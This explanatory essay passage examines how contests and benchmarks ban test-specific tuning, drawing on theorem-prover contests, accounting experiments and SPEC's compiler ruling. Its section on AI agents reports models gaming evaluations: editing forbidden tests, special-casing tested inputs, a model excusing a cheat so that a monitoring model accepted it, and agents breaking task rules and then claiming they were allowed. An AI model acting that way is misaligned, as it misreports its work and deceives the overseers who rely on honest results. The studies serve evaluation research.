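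The clause may also be unenforced. E's 2026 entry mentions a new strategy "hacked into it manually at the last moment" but doesn't explain how the developer chose it. The rules ask entrants to describe such tuning and justify it if it depends on specific problems. The strategy may be general, but readers can't tell. Neither Drodi's description nor E's gives a score on problems the developer held out from tuning. If the panel has accepted strategies discovered on single problems, it is interpreting the third provision loosely or ignoring it.

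Lastly, entrants may not benefit from extreme tuning, because CASC is designed to favor problems they haven't seen. The provers did well on the new problems in 2001, and the organizers concluded that tuning on the library seemed to be effective in general. This explanation is weaker for 2020, when only 111 of the 1,750 problems in the library-based divisions were new, and the equations division had no new problems.

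These explanations are compatible, and the record isn't enough to tell which of them are true. It does suggest why panels act on unsoundness and not on tuning. A single wrong answer proves that a system is unsound, but to exclude a prover as "problem specific", a panel would have to show that the prover's methods shouldn't be expected to work on problems that may not exist yet.

### When a method generalizes but isn't useful

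Another 2020 case tests the word "usefully". One division contained 10,000 problems exported from HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. Entrants could train on 2,000 other problems from the same export, and their systems could keep learning during the contest. MaLARea reported solving 7,054 problems, more than twice as many as the best-ranked system. Its developer then pointed out that some of the proofs never used the statement they were supposed to prove.

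The axioms of those problems contradicted each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. MaLARea had found the contradiction and learned to reuse it, "quite mercilessly" in the developer's words, in 1,532 problems. E had one such proof and iProver had three.

MaLARea's trick was valid and fully automatic, and it generalized perfectly in the sense that it would work on any new problem with the same faulty axioms. But it was no use to someone who wants a theorem proved, because it only shows that the axioms prove everything. One such proof is valuable because it reveals the fault, and the other 1,531 add nothing. In this case, the discovery led the HOL4 developers to fix a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

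The organizers planned a counting rule for the next contest instead of arguing about whether this was a general-purpose technique. Only one proof from each contradictory set of axioms would count towards the ranking. The rule is exact, implies no wrongdoing and still rewards finding contradictions. It was also easy to adopt, because MaLARea was in the unranked demonstration division and would have led by a wide margin even without the 1,532 proofs.

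### Bans on recognizing the test

Related contests have used narrower bans. In the 2010s SMT-COMP, a contest for solvers that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic, prohibited entrants from relying on syntactic features they had already identified in its benchmarks, and called this cheating. SV-COMP, for tools that verify software, prohibited entrants from adjusting a tool's settings by testing for a particular file name, directory name or comment. The SAT Competition instead required entrants to contribute new problems. The SMT-COMP and SV-COMP wording is easier to apply than "general purpose", because someone can search the code for the forbidden test. But it does not cover a solver whose settings fit the whole collection too closely without recognizing any particular feature of it.

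AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning contests, had to write such a ban during a contest. Entrants submitted learning systems that had to perform in several simulated environments, and the contest's software gave each system the name of its environment. Some submissions used the name to choose which code to run. An organizer, jyotish, in *[Announcement] Environment specific logic is not allowed*, called this "against the spirit of the competition" and required an approach that "works in the same way for all the environments". The organizers planned to inspect code by hand and invalidate any entry that broke the rule.

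An edit to the announcement then added an exception that let entrants use an environment's name to look up its minimum and maximum rewards. The literal wording of the ban had prohibited this too. If one environment gives up to 10 points and another up to 40, a system may need the range to put both on the same scale so that a single method can work everywhere. The ban was overinclusive because it described code that depends on the name, which is only evidence of the harm. The harm is a separate solution for each environment.

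It was probably underinclusive as well, because a system could recognize its environment from its observations and behave differently without ever reading the name. A good learner will do some of this, so an inspector would have to decide when it becomes "environment-specific logic". One participant also remarked that the 30-megabyte limit on files was generous, since the contest's baseline system took up about 7 megabytes, or perhaps 3 without data needed only for training. That would leave room for several separately trained networks.

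Participants' replies show a benefit and a drawback of announcing a ban late. One had been thinking of writing environment-specific code and was glad to have read the announcement "before wasting my time", which is direct evidence that the ban deterred one participant. Another complained that teams had already used the forbidden method to rank highly and asked whether the organizers would rerank them. The organizer replied that such entries wouldn't count for the leaderboard.

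The evaluator could have avoided much of this by withholding the name and supplying the reward range directly, since the range was the only thing the exception allowed entrants to get from the name. CASC did something similar in 2004, when it gave provers the problems under neutral file names.

### Choices for the drafter

CASC's clause requires techniques to be "expected" to extend to new problems, but it doesn't specify whose expectation counts. If the entrant's own belief is enough, the panel can hardly ever prove a breach, but if the panel's belief decides, entrants have to predict it. A middle course is to ask what a competent specialist would expect after reading the entrant's description and code. The drafter should also fix the date of the expectation. If that date is in June, a method that looked general then did not break the rule by failing on new problems in July, although the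 failure is a reason to re-examine the method. CASC already asks entrants to predict their performance in each division, and a separate prediction for unseen problems would record their expectations before the results are known.

The clause also doesn't say which unseen problems it means, whether next year's additions to the library or anything a mathematician might ask. Pelletier and colleagues explain that this can't be fully answered because in most areas of AI nobody knows the extent of the problem space, so nobody can draw a random sample from it. But an evaluator can specify a narrower population. In 2000 CASC ran a division on set theory, in one axiom system, so that entrants could tune for it openly. This tuning was legitimate because the organizers had said what the division was meant to measure. The division lasted one year, for lack of interest.

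CASC assigns the burden of proof differently for its two grounds for disqualification. A prover found to be unsound is disqualified unless it can be shown that the fault didn't matter. An entrant who tuned a system has to explain what was done, but the system is excluded only if the panel deems it problem specific. An evaluator could apply the first rule to the riskiest conduct, so that an entrant who had tuned on individual test problems would have to show that the tuning also helps on others. This seems fair, since the entrant has the earlier versions of the system and can easily run the comparison.

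Disclosure has to be specific enough to support that comparison. "We tuned our strategies on the library" is true of almost every serious prover and helps nobody. A usable clause might read:

> Entrants may use only methods that a specialist in the field would expect to improve results on new problems of the kind described in section 1. They must list the problems they used for tuning or training and report the system's scores on other problems, with and without that tuning. If an entrant doesn't provide these scores, the panel may treat the tuning as specific to the test.

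The first sentence is still a standard, and two specialists could disagree about it. The second is a rule, and a small team could comply by setting aside a fifth of the library before tuning. An entrant could cheat by looking at those problems first, or by trying many random splits and reporting the best one. The evaluator can reduce the risk of split-shopping by choosing the split.

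## How people and AI models respond to precise and vague bans

If a clause permits only methods "a specialist would expect" to generalize, entrants have to decide how much tuning to do before they know how much the panel will allow. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out when people in this position will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

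### Too much caution or too little

Uncertainty about where the law draws the line affects people in two opposite ways. Someone who crosses the line may go unpunished, which makes crossing it more attractive. But each step back lowers the chance of a penalty, so people can benefit from holding back further than the law's purpose requires. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty and how uncertain the line is.

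In an invented example, an entrant can spend up to 100 hours tuning a system to a public test. Each hour brings publicity worth one point, which the entrant keeps whatever happens. The ideal limit is 50 hours, and the panel imposes a penalty of 80 points on anyone who exceeds its line. If the line is equally likely to fall anywhere in a certain range, the expected gain from stopping within that range is:

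hours − 80 × (hours − bottom of range) / width of range

| Where the line may fall | Entrant's best choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 hours | 50 hours | 50 |
| 40 to 60 | 40 hours | 40 |
| 30 to 70 | 30 hours | 30 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 hours | 20 |

With moderate uncertainty, the entrant gives up 10 or 20 hours of harmless tuning. When the line could be anywhere, each extra hour adds only one percentage point to the chance of a penalty. The hour gains 1 point and adds 0.8 points to the expected penalty, so the entrant tunes as much as possible. A penalty of 120 points wouldn't make the entrant stop at 50 hours, because every hour would then lose more points than it gained and the entrant wouldn't tune at all. The panel can solve this problem only by making its line more predictable, for instance by publishing its rulings.

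The entrant in this example estimates the odds correctly. Economists who also assume that people dislike risk expect even more caution under a vague law. Korobkin predicts the opposite error, too little caution, because of self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit thought the same facts favoured their own side. An entrant with this bias might believe that the line lies between 60 and 80 hours when it really lies between 40 and 60. The entrant would stop at 60 hours, thinking that was careful, and would lose almost every time.

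The same bias should produce more disputes, because entrants and their rivals would each expect the panel to agree with them. Hindsight bias also works against entrants, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A panel that has seen a method fail on new problems may decide that nobody could have expected it to work. Entrants who foresee this will be more cautious. Korobkin concedes that these effects work in different directions and that behavioural research doesn't show which is stronger.

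Precise rules can also change what people consider decent behavior. Standard economic analysis predicts that under a ban on noise above 100 decibels, a selfish neighbour will play music at 99 decibels beside a sleeper's window. Korobkin adds that considerate neighbours may do the same, because they take the limit as a sign that anything quieter is acceptable. In a contest, a team that would have made one submission a month might treat a cap of two a week as an allowance and make 104 a year.

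### Tax advisers and auditors

Accounting researchers have tested some of these predictions on working professionals. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews many of the results. In one of the reviewed studies, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments in which tax practitioners decided how aggressively to report a client's taxes under either a vague verbal threshold or a stricter numerical one.

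Practitioners given the verbal threshold interpreted its wording generously. Those given the numerical threshold couldn't do that, so they judged the evidence for the client's position more generously. Their decisions were as aggressive as the first group's, although the numerical threshold was meant to be stricter.

The cases were hypothetical, and the result applies only to numbers that people have to estimate. A practitioner can exaggerate the strength of a legal argument, but a server log records exactly how many submissions an entrant made. A limit on how similar training data may be to test questions is more like the tax threshold if entrants choose how to measure similarity.

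Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one large firm instead of running an experiment. The auditors recalled 515 attempts by clients at earnings management, which means biasing the accounts to get a desired result, and reported whether they had made the client correct the accounts. In some cases the client had restructured the transaction itself, for example by changing the terms of a contract. In the others, the client had only made a convenient estimate or judgment.

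| Accounting standard | Corrected when the client had not restructured | Corrected when the client had restructured |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Precise | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

A precise standard strengthened the auditor's position against clients who had not planned around it, some of whom seemed unaware of the rule. But clients who had planned around it could show they complied, and auditors rarely argued with them. Restructured transactions made up 23 per cent of the attempts under precise standards and 7 per cent under imprecise ones, as McBarnet's theory of creative compliance predicts.

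Even so, auditors corrected 51 per cent of all attempts under precise standards and only 39 per cent under imprecise ones, so creative compliance didn't cancel out the advantage of having a clear rule to point to. But the survey doesn't settle which form works better, because it doesn't capture the attempts that either form deterred, and auditors could report only the attempts they noticed and remembered. Precise standards also tend to cover different subjects, such as leases, from imprecise ones, which cover subjects such as the likely cost of a lawsuit.

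In most experiments on auditors, vague wording made it easier to give in to a client. Trompeter (1994) found that audit partners were more willing to allow an accounting treatment that raised the client's income when the standard was less precise. But Nelson points out that most of these experiments gave auditors a reason to please the client. When Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) described a client that exposed the auditor to a high risk of litigation, experienced audit staff interpreted a vague requirement more conservatively. Vague wording lets people follow their incentives, so its effect depends on whether pressure from the client or the risk of litigation is stronger.

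### Financial executives

The executives who prepare a company's accounts respond differently from the auditors who check them. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. The officers reported less aggressively under the vaguer standard and agreed with each other more. The agreement is surprising because the usual argument for precise standards is that they make companies' accounts comparable.

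*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* also reports that a strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, made executives less aggressive under the precise standard but not under the vague one.

In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated part of this work with 135 experienced preparers of accounts from the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a company whose profit was just short of analysts' forecasts. The company could close the gap only by treating a lease as a rental rather than a purchase. The lease ran for seven years with an option on an eighth, so participants also had to judge whether to count the extra year. Some received the 75 per cent threshold for the share of the asset's life covered by the lease, while others had to decide whether the lease covered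 "the major part" of that life.

The researchers also varied whether the company's managers had short-term or long-term incentives. Some participants read that the managers could sell their shares at any time, and others that they had to wait at least five years. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely a rental) to 10 (definitely a purchase). With the vague wording, the average answer fell from 6.9 under the short-term incentive to 5.1 under the long-term one. With the precise wording, it rose by 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. Hunter and colleagues conclude that vague wording restrains aggressive reporting better under short-term incentives, and precise wording under long-term ones.

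Agoglia and colleagues attributed their result partly to executives' fear that regulators would second-guess a judgment call. They also found that executives under the vague standard thought more about the lease's economic substance. Hunter and colleagues found some support for the explanation based on economic substance, but none for the explanation based on fear of second-guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the vague standard was stricter. People given the phrase "the major part" took it to mean 63 per cent on average. By that reading, a lease covering 70 per cent of an asset's life would count as a purchase, but under the 75 per cent threshold it would count as a rental. Adjusting statistically for each person's reading didn't change the results. But only 26 of the 67 people in the vague group gave a figure between 70 and 80 per cent, and among them the pattern was similar but no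 longer statistically significant.

Hunter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peytcheva (2018) that used a picture that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Participants had a financial incentive to call it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, precise and general guidelines led to the same results. When it was ambiguous, participants with general guidelines were less likely to call it a rabbit than those with precise ones. As with the tax practitioners, a precise rule did little to restrain people when the evidence was ambiguous.

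Field data give reason to doubt the size of these effects. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined how companies treated leases when Australia and Britain moved from national to international accounting standards. Neither removing the numerical thresholds nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased how often they treated leases as purchases. Companies can renegotiate real leases and may keep following old habits, so a change of wording may matter much less in practice than in a hypothetical case.

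Another study of company accounts, *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, found that managers on average used the freedom in vaguer standards to describe transactions better. Some exploited it when they had strong reasons to, such as when the company was near bankruptcy, issuing shares or close to an earnings target. An AI company that is a week from a launch and one point behind a rival has a similar incentive to exploit a vague ban.

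### People who want to comply

Precise wording also helps people who aren't trying to evade it. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked participants to edit a document. The task had eight versions, which varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether they came with a review of the work.

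The researchers had expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to work better when combined with an appeal to good faith. They report that people performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones, at least in work like editing, where people need to be told what to do. Editing offers few of the temptations of a contest, so the experiment is better evidence about entrants who are confused by a ban than about those determined to get around it. The result supports writing out the procedural parts of a ban in full, such as which data an entrant has to set aside and when.

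Examples can also mislead people who want to comply. In two experiments, Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007, *Accounting standards, implementation guidance, and example-based reasoning*) found that readers tend to give their own case the same treatment as the example in the guidance. If an evaluator illustrates "general purpose" only with permitted techniques, entrants will probably conclude too readily that theirs is permitted. MLPerf's practice of listing both legal and illegal techniques should reduce this risk.

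### From accountants to contest entrants

Accountants and contest entrants are both experts with a stake in the outcome, and both know more about their own work than the people who check it. The finding most likely to carry over to contests is that when a rule's wording leaves people less room for interpretation, they look for that room in the evidence instead, because this requires only a motive and some uncertain facts. Entrants who have to show that their tuning generalizes can look for a favorable sample, just as tax practitioners looked for a favorable view of a client's case.

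The finding that vague standards restrain executives is less likely to carry over to contests. Companies face auditors, regulators and lawsuits, and Nelson concludes that vague standards work best with vigorous enforcement. A contest panel is usually a few volunteers who see the entry once. CASC's reports on its early contests and on 2020 mention no disqualification for tuning, so an entrant has much less to fear from a panel than an executive has from a regulator. A vague ban with weak enforcement is more like the case in the last row of the table of tuning hours, where the entrant tunes up to the limit.

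The executives in the experiments also had all the relevant facts on a few pages and made one decision, while someone who tunes a theorem prover makes thousands of small choices over several months and may not know whether the result is specific to the test. Fear of the panel can't help that person choose correctly unless they can measure generalization.

Nelson uses these studies to predict the direction of an effect but not its size, even for accountants. An evaluator has no good reason to expect the 62 and 15 per cent correction rates in a machine learning contest.

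### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

An AI agent receives the ban in the text that comes with its task. Researchers can change a sentence and run the same task again, so the effect of wording is much easier to study in AI agents than in chief financial officers.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the unit tests for programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. Unit tests are short programs that run code and compare its output with the expected answer. If the description implied that the right output was 2, for instance, an altered test might require 3. Any program that passes the altered tests has violated the description, so an honest model should score zero.

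The researchers made 103 such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software. One version of each task changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. Models could normally see and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times.

On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, the researchers compared four instructions. All four contained the same sentence in bold capitals forbidding changes to the tests.

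| Instruction | What it asked for, besides leaving the tests alone |
|---|---|
| A (loosest) | Follow the description and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the description |
| C | Also look for faulty tests and explain them; correct code matters more than passing faulty tests |
| D (strictest) | Also look for faulty tests; on finding one, stop and explain it, and don't shape the code to pass it |

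OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 per cent of tasks under instructions A and B. Under instruction D, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and o3 on 33 per cent. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks.

Instruction A was arguably unfair because it required models to pass tests that no correct program could pass. Instruction B removed that requirement, but the two OpenAI models still cheated at a similar rate, so the contradiction can't fully explain the cheating.

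On the SWE-bench tasks, the wording mattered much less. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the contradictory tasks under an instruction like D and 66 per cent under one like B. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 50 and 55 per cent.

Models also differed in how they broke the ban. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instruction expressly forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. They often left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them without doing the job, for example by treating the tested inputs as special cases. This had the same effect as creative compliance, whether or not the models had deliberately interpreted the ban.

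One case resembles the behavior of the tax practitioners. Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but an altered test required the program to prefer an outdated setting. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as preserving compatibility with older versions. The researchers were using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, to look for cheating, and Opus 4 accepted the excuse.

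### Why the stricter instruction worked

GPT-5's cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, but precision is a poor explanation because the most precise ban, on editing the tests, was the same in all four instructions. The wording added in D was closer to a standard, because somebody has to judge whether a programmer shaped the code to pass a faulty test or just wrote it badly. D also stated the purpose of the work and what the model should do if it couldn't finish honestly.

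Emphasis doesn't explain much either. A and B had a whole sentence in bold capitals and still produced cheating on most tasks. D capitalized two more words, "STOP" and "NOT", so emphasis may still have had a small effect.

The evidence is strongest for giving models a permitted way to stop. In the main SWE-bench runs, models had instructions to stop if they found a faulty test, but the system made them complete a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures. In another version, a model could end the run at once by submitting a phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12. Changing the wording alone had lowered GPT-5's rate by only 12 percentage points.

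Offering a way out had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only worked better for models that mostly edited them, but it didn't prevent other ways of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but models also did worse on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues say that offering a way out reduced performance on those tasks relatively little.

Contest scoring has to make it worthwhile for agents to report faulty problems. If an agent gets no points for reporting a faulty problem and one point for passing it dishonestly, entrants have a reason to train their agents not to report. The evaluator could instead remove a problem from everyone's total once an agent correctly reports it as faulty. An agent that reports a sound problem as faulty would still get no credit for that problem.

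The tasks in ImpossibleBench are also unusual in having no honest solution, so these rates don't show how often a model would take the way out too early, or keep trying honestly, on a difficult problem that can be solved.

### Evidence from ordinary evaluations

Models also cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had tried its programming and AI research tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that the newest models still raised their scores, for example by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference, which is consistent with the ImpossibleBench results for instructions A and B, where a plain prohibition had little effect without an alternative.

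Newer models behave similarly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which a model must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task had a defined scope and a set of rules, and every model in the analysis sometimes tried to go outside the scope or break the rules, for example by searching the internet for a solution. The institute used another AI model to find these attempts and treats its counts as minimums.

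When AISI asked models about such actions afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. This resembles the self-serving bias Korobkin describes, although the cause may be quite different. Better wording could correct a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't have been enough in every case, because some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

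The institute found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training matters more. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that wording tested on this year's agents will work on next year's. Agents can also copy each other's bad methods, as coding agents did with invalid entries in the model-training contest Parameter Golf.

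None of these studies varied only the precision of a ban. An evaluator could easily do this by giving the same agents the same tasks, with the same opportunities to game the tests. Half the runs would include a list of forbidden acts, and the other half would include a general ban on defeating the purpose of the tests. The tasks should allow some methods that the list doesn't mention, because a precise ban is most likely to fail against those.

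## Combining both forms: SPEC's ban on benchmark-specific methods

An evaluator can also add precise tests to a general ban. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include rival makers of processors and servers, publishes SPEC CPU, a set of benchmarks that buyers use to compare machines. SPEC's 2017 rules dealt with test-specific optimization mainly through a general standard. In 2026, two years after a ruling against Intel's compiler, SPEC kept the standard and added precise tests to it.

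### Why the score depends on the compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Most programs have many correct translations, some much faster than others. An optimization is a method for finding a faster one.

SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code, and vendors choose the compiler, which is often their own. The score for each program is a reference machine's run time divided by the tested system's run time. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds and a newer system took 2,956, for a score of 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so with ten programs it is the tenth root of their product.

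SPEC allows a good deal of tuning. For the "base" score, vendors must use the same compiler options for every program in the same language, with a few exceptions. For the optional "peak" score, they may choose different options for each program. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* explains that vendors may improve their compilers to raise SPEC scores, but the improvements must benefit other programs too.

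### The general standard of 2017

Under rule 1.4 of SPEC's 2017 rules, anyone who publishes a result claims that the methods behind it produce correct code and improve performance for "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The vendor must also document and support the methods and recommend them for such a class. SPEC admits in the same rule that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between optimizations that help other programs as well as its benchmarks and those designed only for the benchmarks.

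More specific rules follow, such as Rule 2.2.1, which forbids vendors to use the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in compiler options. Under Rule 1.9, a specific rule normally takes priority over the general principles. The principles decide a question when the specific rules conflict, are unclear or don't cover it, or when technical change has made them obsolete. SPEC can then issue a ruling and amend the rules to prevent the same question from coming up again.

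Rule 2.2.1 doesn't cover a compiler that recognizes a benchmark by the shape of its code instead of its name. The vendor still can't assume the method is allowed, because rule 1.9 requires the question to be decided under rule 1.4. If a specific rule clearly allows the method, that rule normally prevails.

### The ruling on Intel's compiler

Xalancbmk, one of the ten programs in each of the 2017 integer suites, converts XML documents into other formats such as HTML. In a note added to published results by January 29, 2024, SPEC ruled that the compiler was speeding up this program "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC cited rule 1.4, said that the transformation had narrow applicability, and announced that it would publish no more results that used it. It left the existing results in its database with the note attached. The note doesn't describe the transformation,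 so outsiders can't judge how narrow it was.

ServeTheHome checked about 100 records and reported the notes in February 2024 in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*. The note appeared on results from the 2022 versions of Intel's compiler but not on those from version 2023.2.3. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the final count of flagged results at more than 2,600.

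In *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, Morphy attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit, but SPEC's note doesn't mention one. The optimization was already gone from Intel's compiler when the notes appeared, so ServeTheHome suspected that somebody had found it much earlier. One of the marked results had been public since April 2023.

SPEC's members review results before SPEC publishes them, but they evidently missed the optimization many times. A reviewer sees the compiler options, which were the same for every C++ program in the marked result, but not what the compiler does with each program.

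The effect on scores is known only from estimates. TechRadar quotes the website Phoronix, which put the gain at 9 per cent on the overall integer speed score (one copy of each program) and about 4 per cent on the integer rate score (many copies at once). If the whole gain came from one program in ten, that program's own speed-up must have been:

speed: 1.09<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.4 times as fast

rate: 1.04<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.5 times as fast

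ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a marked result with an unmarked one from a newer server, whose processors had nearly the same design but ran slightly faster. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs and clearly lower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome inferred that the optimization raised the overall score by less than 10 per cent. This fits the Phoronix estimates, but the servers differed in other ways. A proper test would run the same machine with the optimization on and off.

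Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's decision and was focused on "real world workload performance". It did not defend the optimization or admit to designing it for the benchmark.

The ruling left the meaning of rule 1.4 unclear. SPEC didn't say how many other programs a method has to help, or by how much. A compiler developer who read the note would learn that one unnamed transformation was too narrow, but little about which other methods were too narrow.

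### Four tests for a "benchmark special"

SPEC (2026) released a new version of its benchmarks on May 5, 2026, and planned to stop accepting results from the 2017 version six months later. The new rules ban "benchmark specials", which are performance methods "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The word "reasonably" means the definition is still a standard. But SPEC defines a compiler's "performance method" as a single optimization with only the parts it needs to work independently, so a vendor can't defend a narrow trick by bundling it with a larger, useful optimization.

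SPEC then provides two tests that it calls objective and two sets of criteria that it calls subjective.

**Test A** shows that a method is a benchmark special. It is enough to demonstrate any one of the following:

- The method recognizes the benchmark from SPEC-specific information, such as a name or file path.
- The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code, inputs or outputs.
- The method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

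**Test B** shows that a method is not a benchmark special. To pass, it must speed up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75 per cent. The tester compares the median of 10 runs with the method on to the median of 10 runs with it off.

**Criteria C** are signs of a benchmark special, such as conditions too specific to reasonably arise in a real program. **Criteria D** are signs of a legitimate method, such as benefits to very different pieces of code or acceptance by an open-source compiler project.

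The committee considers C and D if both A and B are demonstrated, or if neither is. Suppose, for example, that one benchmark plans delivery routes and repeatedly looks up the same few addresses. The compiler adds a small cache of recent results, so repeated look-ups take almost no time.

| Version of the optimization | A shown? | B shown? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler adds the store only if the file has the benchmark's name, and no other program gains | Yes | No | Banned |
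| It adds the store to any repeated look-up, and a widely used database gains 3% | No | Yes | Allowed |
| As in the row above, but the store holds exactly 37 results, a number the vendor took from the benchmark's data | Yes | Yes | C and D decide |
| It adds the store only if each record is exactly 48 bytes, as in the benchmark; the best gain elsewhere is 1.2%, and nobody can prove where the 48 came from | No | No | C and D decide |

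To judge the store of 37 results, the committee could use a criterion in D about "magic numbers", meaning constants built into a method. Under this criterion, it counts in the vendor's favour if a similar number is close to the best choice for at least one real program. If the database also runs best with a store of 35 to 40 results, the choice of 37 is probably harmless even though it came from the benchmark.

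The 48-byte condition is harder to judge. Many programs have records of that size, so the condition isn't absurdly specific, but there is no obvious reason to exclude records of 40 or 56 bytes. The vendor could demonstrate a gain above 1.75 per cent with a small program written for the purpose, but SPEC treats such a program as weak evidence under D. A better option for the vendor would be to remove the condition and look for a real program that gains, as in the second row. SPEC can ask the vendor to remove the condition, because its rules let it require a tester to make an optimization more general.

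The criteria have no weights, and SPEC doesn't specify how to decide a case in which they are evenly balanced. The committee also reserves the right to review a case if the result of Test A or Test B seems to contradict the definition, so even a clear pass on Test B may not be final.

In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Silber-Chaussumier describes the committee she chairs as volunteers from competing companies, including AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA. They know compilers well enough to judge such questions, but they also have a commercial interest in the answers. That interest is a good reason to settle as many cases as possible with A and B.

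Test A would closely fit the Intel ruling, since SPEC found that the compiler relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. Intel could then have tried to satisfy Test B, which would have moved the case to Tests C and D. A vendor might also dispute that its information could "only" have come from SPEC, because many of the benchmarks are adapted from open-source programs that anyone can study.

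### How often a useless method would pass

Running times vary by chance, so a method that does nothing will sometimes appear to give a gain of more than 1.75 per cent. If the runs are independent and their times follow a normal distribution, the median of 10 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.372 times that of a single run. For the difference between two such medians:

standard deviation of the difference ≈ √2 × 0.372 × noise per run ≈ 0.526 × noise per run

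With noise of 1 per cent per run, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.526 percentage points. The threshold is 3.33 standard deviations above zero, so a useless method passes about 0.04 per cent of the time. With noise of 2 per cent, the threshold is only 1.66 standard deviations above zero.

| Noise per run | Chance that a useless method passes | Expected passes in 1,000 programs | Chance of at least one pass |
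|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Practically zero | 0 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.4 | 36% |
| 1.5% | 1.3% | 13 | Nearly certain |
| 2% | 4.8% | 48 | Nearly certain |

Noise is often well below 1 per cent, but it depends on the program. In the marked result discussed above, the three runs of every program agreed to within 1 per cent. In another server's result (SPEC, 2024), one program took 350, 352 and 362 seconds, a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent, while another took 489 seconds every time. A vendor who tries many programs will therefore get most of its false passes from the noisy ones.

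Even an honest vendor that wants a convincing demonstration will naturally try its method on many programs and present the one with the largest gain. This is the same selection problem as publishing the best of many variants. SPEC requires only one program, and Test B doesn't account for how many the vendor tried.

### Which safeguards help

SPEC must be able to review the source code, build scripts and test inputs of any program a vendor uses in these tests. The committee can therefore repeat the measurement, which is the best protection against luck. With 2 per cent noise, a program that passed by luck has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing again. If the vendor privately retested its 48 lucky programs, about two would pass again, but each of those would still have only a 4.8 per cent chance of passing when SPEC repeated the measurement. Using 40 runs instead of 10 would also help by reducing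 the chance of a false pass at this noise level to below 0.1 per cent.

The program also has to be independently written, widely used and of production quality, so the vendor can't write one for the purpose. If the vendor tests only a piece of a program, the data must be what the full program would produce from one of its inputs. The vendor has to measure the gain on a system that customers can buy.

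None of this rules out a real coincidence. A narrow method might speed up one program in 1,000 by 3 per cent, and if the vendor finds that program, the gain will appear every time anyone repeats the test. Adding an optimization can also shift other code in memory, which may make a program consistently faster on a given machine for reasons unrelated to the method. SPEC's remaining protection is its right to review a method that passes Test B but seems to meet the definition of a benchmark special.

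Test B also applies to any portion of a program, however small. A method that speeds up a loop by 2 per cent passes even if the loop takes only 1 per cent of the running time and the whole program gains about 0.02 per cent. An evaluator that borrows the test could require a gain on whole programs, ask how many programs the entrant tried, and choose some of the programs itself.

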